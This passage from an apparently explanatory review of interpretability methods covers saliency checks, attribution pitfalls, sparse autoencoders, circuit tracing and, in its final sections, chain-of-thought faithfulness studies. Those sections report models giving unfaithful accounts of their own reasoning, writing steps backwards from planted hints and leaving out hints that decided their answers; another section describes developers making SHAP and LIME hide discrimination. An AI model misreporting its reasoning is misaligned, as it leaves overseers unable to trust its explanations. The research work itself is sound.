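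In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without using a network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

Later work qualified these findings. *Sanity Checks* had mostly used pictures of one object, where highlighting the object's outline is plausible whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those for a random network, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*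 (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to it, including a version of SHAP designed for networks.

A failure on one kind of picture may therefore not carry over to another. The check can rule out a method for a particular use, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is faithful, because a map that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also pass.

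### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Deleting the highest-ranked features is a common test of faithfulness, but it has a serious flaw when the features are pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from showing the network a kind of picture it had never seen, rather than from the loss of useful information.

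They therefore proposed removing pixels and then retraining. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. If a method finds the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall sharply. They compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three large photo datasets.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random, no matter what share of the pixels was removed. They also did no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients for noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much those gradients vary.

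Scores on this test depend partly on the shape of the area removed, so the popular methods' poor results do not prove that they are useless. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed this without using any explanation. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels had been removed, but 28% accurate when a single random rectangle of the same area had been removed instead. Scattered gaps do little damage because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information.

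Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on small photographs. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were removed, whereas Grad-CAM's smoother maps did find important regions. Smoothing another method's maps made its results as good as Grad-CAM's.

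Another limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one the scores described. For example, X-rays might have the hospital's name printed in both the left and right corners, and a network might read only the left one. A map that highlights the left corner would be exactly right. But if we delete that corner and retrain, the new network can learn to read the right corner instead, without losing accuracy. The test measures how much useful information is left in the images, which is only indirectly related to what the original network used.

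### Faults that nobody is looking for

Attribution has exposed copyright tags, message headers and other shortcuts, but these successes do not show how many shortcuts it missed. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measured this by adding artificial signals to datasets and training models that verifiably relied on them as shortcuts. It then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, methods that score a model's use of human concepts, and rankings of influential training examples.

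All three were ineffective when the user did not already know what the planted signal was. They did especially badly on hard-to-see signals, such as a blurred background. This makes sense for attribution, because a heat map shows where in the picture the score is high but not which property of that region matters. Someone who sees a highlighted background might think of grass or sky and never consider blur.

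Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attribution suggested that a model depended on a planted signal when it did not. A false alarm could lead a developer to waste time on a fault that isn't there, or to discard a sound model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective". It introduces a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal an unknown signal. The evidence comes from datasets with planted signals, so researchers know which models rely on them. A developer with one suspect model has no such known models for comparison, and still has to recognise the signal even if the information is present in an explanation.

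### When explanations disagree

A developer who is unsure about one method's scores may run a second method and find that it ranks the features differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things, as in the example of the box's volume. Users need to decide which quantity they want, and they can't settle this by taking the majority result. In the opening example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give +1, but the gradient of −4 correctly describes the effect of a small change.

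One response is to train the model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training, and recommends using explanations alongside other checks. Such training would be an improvement if it worked by making the model closer to linear, because all these methods reliably describe how a linear model behaves. But agreement alone is not evidence of accuracy, so someone would have to check that the model had become easier to predict.

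### Rankings that flip after retraining

Even a single method can give different rankings if developers retrain the model. Suppose a lender records each applicant's annual and monthly income, and the annual figure is always twelve times the monthly one. One network might learn to use only the annual figure and another only the monthly figure. They would make identical decisions, but SHAP with a fixed baseline would give all the credit to a different feature in each.

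Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of features cannot always be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once, where complete means that it orders every pair of features. If two equally good models use a pair of features in opposite ways, a stable and complete ranking has to give the same order for both, so it is wrong about one of them. For features that are exactly interchangeable, retraining reverses the order half the time.

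Features are rarely exact duplicates, but they are often strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. In their lending example, either income or the debt-to-income ratio may rank as the main factor, depending only on the random seed, which could change the reason a lender gives for refusing a loan.

Three independent researchers wrote this recent preprint. Proof-checking software has verified the mathematics, which makes an error in the logic unlikely but does not show how well the assumptions fit real models. The central argument is short enough for most readers to check. The survey deserves more caution until others have repeated it.

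The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their feature scores. Caraker and colleagues report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings flip. They also give a formula for the number of models needed to separate two features, 2.71 × (noise / gap)², where the gap is the average difference between the features' scores and the noise is the typical variation in that difference. If the noise is three times the gap, 25 models are needed. If there is no real gap, no number of models is enough, and the features should be reported as tied.

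Averaging the scores across models shows which features models trained on this data tend to use, which is usually what a scientist studying the data wants to know. But a rejected applicant was judged by one particular model, and the average of 25 others may not describe it. SHAP can be correct about each model even when the rankings flip from one model to the next. The lender could avoid this mismatch by basing its decisions on the average prediction of the 25 models. By the linearity axiom, a feature's average score for an applicant would then be its exact score for the combined model.

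### Explanations that hide discrimination

Errors in feature attribution can be deliberate as well as accidental. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review work by Slack and colleagues (2020) and others showing that a developer can make SHAP and LIME conceal a model's discrimination. The model may rely on a protected attribute such as race while the explanations point to innocuous features.

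An auditor therefore can't treat a clean explanation from the company under investigation as evidence of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. An auditor can still examine the decisions the model made about real people, compare groups with similar finances, and demand access to the model and its training data. These methods also have difficulties, but they don't require trusting an explanation.

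### The case for post-hoc explanation

Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that critics ask too much of post-hoc explanations when they conclude, as they sometimes do from results like these, that people should stop using them. Scientists often learn from simplified models, and an explanation that is wrong in some respects can still lead to a discovery. Oh distinguishes between understanding a model and understanding the thing it models. He thinks explanations can help with the second if researchers state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest.

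Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Beta cells, which make insulin, are central to most accounts of the disease. The best network instead relied on images of two other types of cell and of nerve structures. Attribution and related methods also drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and islets directly. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

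This is a good use of attribution despite the errors described above, because the finding doesn't depend on the heat map being right about the network. The evidence is the measured distance. The researchers used the heat map only to choose what to measure, so a misleading one would have lost them some time.

The defence is less convincing for people who have to act on one explanation without a follow-up study. A doctor seeing a patient can't run a statistical analysis to check the heat map. Oh compares explanations to the idealised models of physics, but a physicist who ignores friction usually knows roughly how large the error is. For attribution on a particular network, nobody knows this without testing the network directly. Oh acknowledges that he relies on a single case and has not made his idea of acceptable limits measurable.

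He also responds to the worry that people see what they expect in an explanation, by pointing out that human experts have the same bias. That is a reason to check both the experts and the explanations, but it does not make an unchecked heat map more reliable.

### Questions that attribution can answer

The gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input wherever the model is differentiable. Occlusion correctly shows what the model would output if one feature returned to its baseline, because it runs the model on that changed input. Neither result extends to larger changes or to several features at once.

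Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide a total, such as the extra £200 on a customer's insurance premium, among the input features, as long as everyone accepts the baseline and the rule for dividing it. But changing a feature that scored £50 will not necessarily save the customer £50, unless the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

With a fixed baseline, these two methods give a score of exactly 0 to any feature that the model ignores. Apart from calculation error, a non-zero score therefore shows that the feature affects the output for at least some inputs. If a lender claims that its model does not use an applicant's region, a non-zero score for region would refute the claim, but a score of 0 would not confirm it, as the shop's customer found with her membership.

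Any feature attribution method can suggest where to look for a fault, but the suggestion becomes evidence only when someone tests it by changing the suspected feature and running the model again. For example, if a developer suspects that a classifier relies on blurred backgrounds, they can sharpen the backgrounds and see whether the classifier's answers change.

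## Tracing the computation inside language models

A language model may complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" because it works out the state and then the state's capital, or because it has memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. Feature attribution could give "Dallas" and "capital" high scores in both cases, since it scores the words of the prompt and not the steps between them and the answer. Someone who knew the steps could predict more. If the model first works out that the state is Texas, replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California should change the answer to Sacramento.

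### Probes and interventions

The simple classifiers that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained on activations are called probes. To look for Texas with a probe, researchers could record the activations for thousands of prompts about American cities, label each prompt with the right state, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for cities in Texas and low for the rest. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the probe also works for cities it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the state.

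As with those earlier classifiers, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when a text is about Texas and 0 otherwise, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe could use that neuron to identify texts about Texas with perfect accuracy, even though the neuron has no effect on the model's answer. Probes also detect only properties that someone thought to label.

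To find out what information the model uses, researchers alter its activations at some layer, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the original. They can set activations to zero or to their average to remove information, push them in a chosen direction (steering), or replace them with activations from a different prompt (patching). If they replace the activations for "Dallas" with those for "Oakland" and the answer becomes "Sacramento", the copied activations influenced the answer. But those activations carry everything the model represents about Oakland at that point, so the result doesn't show whether the model used the state or the city.

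Removal raises the same difficulty as deleting pixels from a photograph, because activations of zero may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Arora and colleagues therefore used averages in the verb experiments described earlier. They judged a circuit, meaning a connected set of components that carries out part of a computation, by how much of the model's preference for the right verb it could preserve:

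score = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the whole model − preference with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every component under study is set to its average. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 with nothing, the score is 0.9. When they removed the circuit instead, the score should have been close to 0, since a high score would mean that the model could produce the preference without the circuit.

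### Sparse autoencoders

A useful intervention changes one internal feature and leaves the others alone, so researchers need some way to separate features. If superposition is common, single neurons will not do. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn a better set of units from the activations themselves:

1. Researchers record a model's activations at one layer for a great many texts.
2. An encoder calculates a strength for every entry in a large dictionary, using a weighted sum and a function that sets most of the strengths to zero.
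3. A decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results, to rebuild the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss with two parts.

In its simplest form, the loss is:

squared distance between original and rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the strengths

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second part, the sparsity penalty, discourages using many entries. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two.

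The triangle from the discussion of superposition shows why the penalty helps. Two neurons represented three features, and feature B produced activations of −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with separate entries for each neuron's positive and negative directions needs two entries to rebuild B, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, while a dictionary with an entry in B's own direction needs only that entry, with a strength of 1. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.137 for the first dictionary and 0.100 for the second. The penalties for C are the same as for B, and the penalty for A is equal under both dictionaries. Training therefore favours the dictionary with entries for A, B and C, even though no one specified that there were three features.

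The penalty also weakens the rebuilt activations. If B's entry has strength *s*, the loss is (1 − *s*)² + 0.1*s*, which is lowest when *s* is 0.95, so the activations are 5% too weak. A larger λ weakens them further, and when λ is 2 or more, the best strength is zero.

The features in a dictionary also don't necessarily match the concepts people have in mind. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They used a related type of dictionary and found no single feature that was active for all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model produces "during", and larger dictionaries divided those contexts more finely. A broad feature can also leave out cases that have features of their own. For example, a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los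 Angeles because each has its own feature.

### Two tests that went badly

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder entries did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the original activations. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of its sparse autoencoder research.

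A probe could do better than a sparse dictionary because it uses the full activations, including information the dictionary's reconstruction misses, and because it is trained on examples labelled with the relevant distinction. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples have often outperformed sparse dictionaries in other studies too.

The DeepMind team still found sparse autoencoders helpful for spotting problems in datasets. A developer has to know what to look for before labelling examples and training a probe. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. That is a fair reply, but it supports using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary only to suggest hypotheses, which someone still has to test by other means.

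*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) raised a different problem. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to nearly 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In an automated test of how well short descriptions fit the autoencoders' entries, entries from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models.

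A network with random weights can't name the capital of Texas, but it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can learn an entry for "Dallas" from that regularity, and a person will find the entry readable. A high average readability score may therefore reflect only patterns in the text, not anything the network learned in training. Entries from a trained model may still capture something it learned, but the evidence has to come from changing an entry's activation and seeing whether this disrupts the model's correct answers, which a random network doesn't have.

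### A readable stand-in for the model

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at one place in a model, so it does not describe how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. Ameisen and colleagues used a related model called a transcoder, which takes a layer's input and predicts its output. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

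The researchers can then replace the model's neurons with the features. For a small 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They counted only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error terms, which are the differences between the original neurons' output and the replacement's. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

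Fixing the attention patterns also makes the arithmetic between features simple, because the effect of one feature on another is then its activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2, and its weight towards a "say Austin" feature is 0.6. It then contributes 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes 0.5 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 1.5.

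In an attribution graph, each feature is a point and each contribution is a line. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of lines, so a program keeps only the points and lines with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines, and researchers sort the features into named groups by hand.

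### From Dallas to Austin

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to output the name of a capital. Both routes led to "say Austin" features and to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku might work differently, so they tested the grouping of features on Haiku itself.

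The researchers suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and "Texas" hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" directly made the model answer with something other than a capital.

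For the most persuasive test, the researchers identified the features for California by using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". We would expect this result if the model works in two steps, but not if it had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Some swaps with places that are not American states also worked, but the new features had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that they fit less naturally into the same computation.

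The graph also contained direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside its two-step reasoning through Texas. Someone with this explanation can predict the result of a swap, but can't conclude that the model would fail without Texas in every similar case.

The tests also vary in how much they prove. The researchers intervene by holding the layers up to a certain point at chosen values, so some effects on features before that point must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answers, which fixing those layers cannot guarantee.

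The researchers also studied how the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". To find out when the model chose the rhyme, they tried steering the ending towards "green" at each token in turn, which worked only at the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned the ending, or the dictionary of features may have lacked the right ones.

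### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the cases they published are successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate relies on experienced researchers' judgment of what is satisfying and does not measure how much of the model anyone understands.

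Error terms are one cause of failure. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the neurons' output. The missing part may be anything from unimportant to decisive, depending on the prompt. In one case, the model refused a request for malicious software written with scrambled spelling. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the request, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words consisted of error terms, so the graph did not show how the model had recognised the request.

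The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which the model looked back for the word that had followed "Aunt". When the model chose option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B beside 1945 but didn't explain how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

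The graphs also show only active features, so they can leave out part of an explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and a familiar person's name suppresses them. If the model then invents a fact about that person, part of the explanation is that one of these features should have been active and wasn't.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the replacement model predicted the original by making the same changes in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers. This is a problem for a method meant to trace long chains of steps, so each chain needs its own test on the original model.

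### When several circuits fit

A circuit can pass its tests without being the only explanation. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, are both active whenever a text mentions Texas, and either is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who keeps P and removes Q will find that P fully explains the behaviour, and one who does the reverse will conclude the same about Q. Removing the proposed circuit reveals the problem, because the model still answers correctly when either one is removed alone.

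Other ambiguities remain after that check. Suppose a neuron has a high activation only when both of its inputs are high. The neuron computes "and" if "high" stands for "true", but it computes "or" if "low" stands for "true", since its output is low whenever at least one input is low. The activations alone do not determine which reading is right.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) counted the possible circuits and interpretations in networks small enough to search completely. In one network that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced all the network's answers. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 possible interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

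They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This seems reasonable for the Dallas prompt, because the swap worked and anyone who wants to change the answer can use it. But two explanations that agree so far may make different predictions about unfamiliar prompts, which matters to someone who wants to know how the model will behave on them. It is also unclear how the count carries over to language models, which have far more parts from which to build alternative explanations but must also handle far more inputs, which could rule many of them out.

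Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared two accounts of how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a range of years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had earlier found neurons that favour years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder that matched the model's next token 59% of the time, and used it to trace the computation on this prompt.

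Many of the features Goodfire chose looked right because they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But the most influential one favoured high numbers whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who had only the labels would have expected every feature to compare the two years, but some did not.

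For the Dallas question, the groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama closely resemble the groups of features found in Claude. Because both the models and the methods differed, this agreement makes it less likely that the intermediate step is a by-product of the transcoder.

### Turning activations into words

More recent methods skip the graph and translate activations directly into text. Anthropic announced one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026). Wes Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Both titles refer to a theory of human consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

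The lens measures which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. A table of slopes called a Jacobian describes how a small change to the activations at one layer changes those at the final layer. The researchers average this table over many positions in 1,000 texts to get *J*. For a new list of activations *h*, they compute *J* × *h*, adjust its scale and pass it to the model's own last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's translation of *h*.

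Averaging matters because an activation's effect can be specific to one prompt. In a question about capitals, activations for Texas push the model towards "Austin". Averaging over many unrelated texts should mostly remove that effect and leave the activations' tendency to make the model say "Texas". An older method, the logit lens, omits *J* and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's format, so it works poorly in early layers. The Jacobian lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

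In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither word appeared in the output. In general, when the researchers didn't tell the model to hold something in mind, the target word almost never appeared in the lens.

The experiment with random networks showed that a plausible list of words is not enough. The researchers therefore asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the lens direction for its choice with the direction for another item. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split broader representations of each item into a part that the lens could express and a remainder, and scaled the two to equal size. Swapping the expressible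 part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, although the remainder made up about 93% of the variation.

The researchers could expect some success because they had built the lens from the effect of activations on words. A more demanding test is whether a swap changes other answers that depend on the concept. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, single out an experiment with a Spanish passage. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called the language French and gave "franc" instead of "peseta" as the country's former currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. With the lens, the researchers had found information that affects answers about the language, but the model used other information to keep writing in Spanish.

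A word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. When the model continued a passage set in the past, "past" never appeared, even though the continuation used the right tense. The word did appear if the model was asked when the events took place. The lens never captured more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

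Neel Nanda replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In the same *External commentary*, he calls the lens useful but expects it to produce many false positives and miss important things. He would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

Natural language autoencoders, the other recent method, write whole phrases, which are easier to understand but harder to check. A description can identify its activations and still contain a false claim. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" was a better test because it checked a prediction about a particular change in the poem. The result supports only the claim about the rhyme, though, and each of the other claims in a description needs its own test.

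### From one prompt to a whole model

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for several open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since published joint replications and extensions of this work through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. The method does not always work, but when it does, an experienced user can usually understand the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

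Tracing more prompts will not by itself explain the whole model, because the connections that matter for one prompt may be irrelevant to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also studied the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. With millions of features, many pairs have large weights but are never active together, so those weights have no effect in practice. For a feature that makes a model say the name of a game, many of the strongest connections had no evident relation to games.

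Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed much of this clutter. It also hides connections through which one feature suppresses another, because such features are seldom active together. By late 2026, researchers had established the causes of some behaviours well enough to predict the effect of a change inside the model, as with Texas and California. Nobody had a complete account of how any large language model works, and even the graph for the Dallas prompt omits most of what the model computed to produce "Austin".

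## When a language model explains itself

People who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer usually ask it or read the reasoning it wrote, called its chain of thought (CoT). Neither requires access to the model's weights, and the explanation is in ordinary English. Many researchers also rely on such text. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

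### Reasons given before and after the answer

A language model uses the words it has already written to produce the next one, so its chain of thought can affect the answer that follows. If someone later asks why it gave that answer, the model writes a new explanation, which cannot have affected the answer.

Training does little to make a model's chain of thought or its reply to "why?" faithful. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, including the reasons people give for their own answers. Developers then train it further by rewarding some outputs over others. The reward for a chain of thought often depends on whether the final answer is right, which favours any text that leads to right answers. The reward for a reply to "why?" often depends on whether people like the reply, which favours explanations that sound convincing. Neither reward depends on whether the text matches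 the activations that produced the answer. The text may still be accurate, but someone has to test whether it is.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then traced the computation inside the model that led to its correct answer, 95. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other found the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

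When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it describes neither of the two paths the researchers had traced. Their tracing is incomplete, so they can't rule out that the model also did something like carrying. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method of calculating.

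Researchers have used the same methods to support some chains of thought and discredit others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they added a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

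### The hint experiment

Because tracing is slow, most researchers test chains of thought from the outside. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
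4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in those cases.

If a model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, its faithfulness rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023, on models that are now old. In some prompts, the position of the right answer followed a pattern in the worked examples. In others, an authority figure suggested an answer. These cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

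Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six types of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six types on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results, as Young reports them, and some of Young's own.

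| Study | Model | Switched answers where the chain of thought acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Young | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| Young | Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

The two rates for DeepSeek-R1 are very different. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges applied different standards, and the hosted model may have changed between the studies. Even on the same transcripts, a language model that judged all of Young's cases found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, while a combination of keyword rules and other models found one in 82.6%. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches in answer may have been due to chance. These percentages are therefore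 poor estimates of how faithful a model is in general.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5%. The number of parameters a model used for each token hardly predicted how often it acknowledged hints.

The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. A rougher count based on keywords found mentions in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer may have no room for it. Many people read only the final answer, and several developers show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original.

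### Omission or falsehood?

Planted hints are artificial, but chains of thought can also be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether X is larger than Y, say yes again when asked whether Y is larger than X, and argue for each answer. The arguments can't both be right, and whatever made the model say yes twice is missing from them. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

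*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint experiments may mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so it may leave out the hint and still be right about the rest. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but such an explanation still doesn't show the reader whether the professor's opinion decided the answer. In most of the cases Young counted, the hint probably did decide it, because the model had chosen a different option without the hint.

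The same paper warns that developers could train models to mention hints without making the explanations reflect what drives the models' decisions. That concern applies to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which trained a small OpenAI model on questions with planted cues. A score for how well a monitor could judge the model from its chain of thought rose from 0.47 to 0.82. This result comes from a single run. The test questions also contained cues, so it doesn't show what would happen with influences that nobody planted.

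### When the model needs the text

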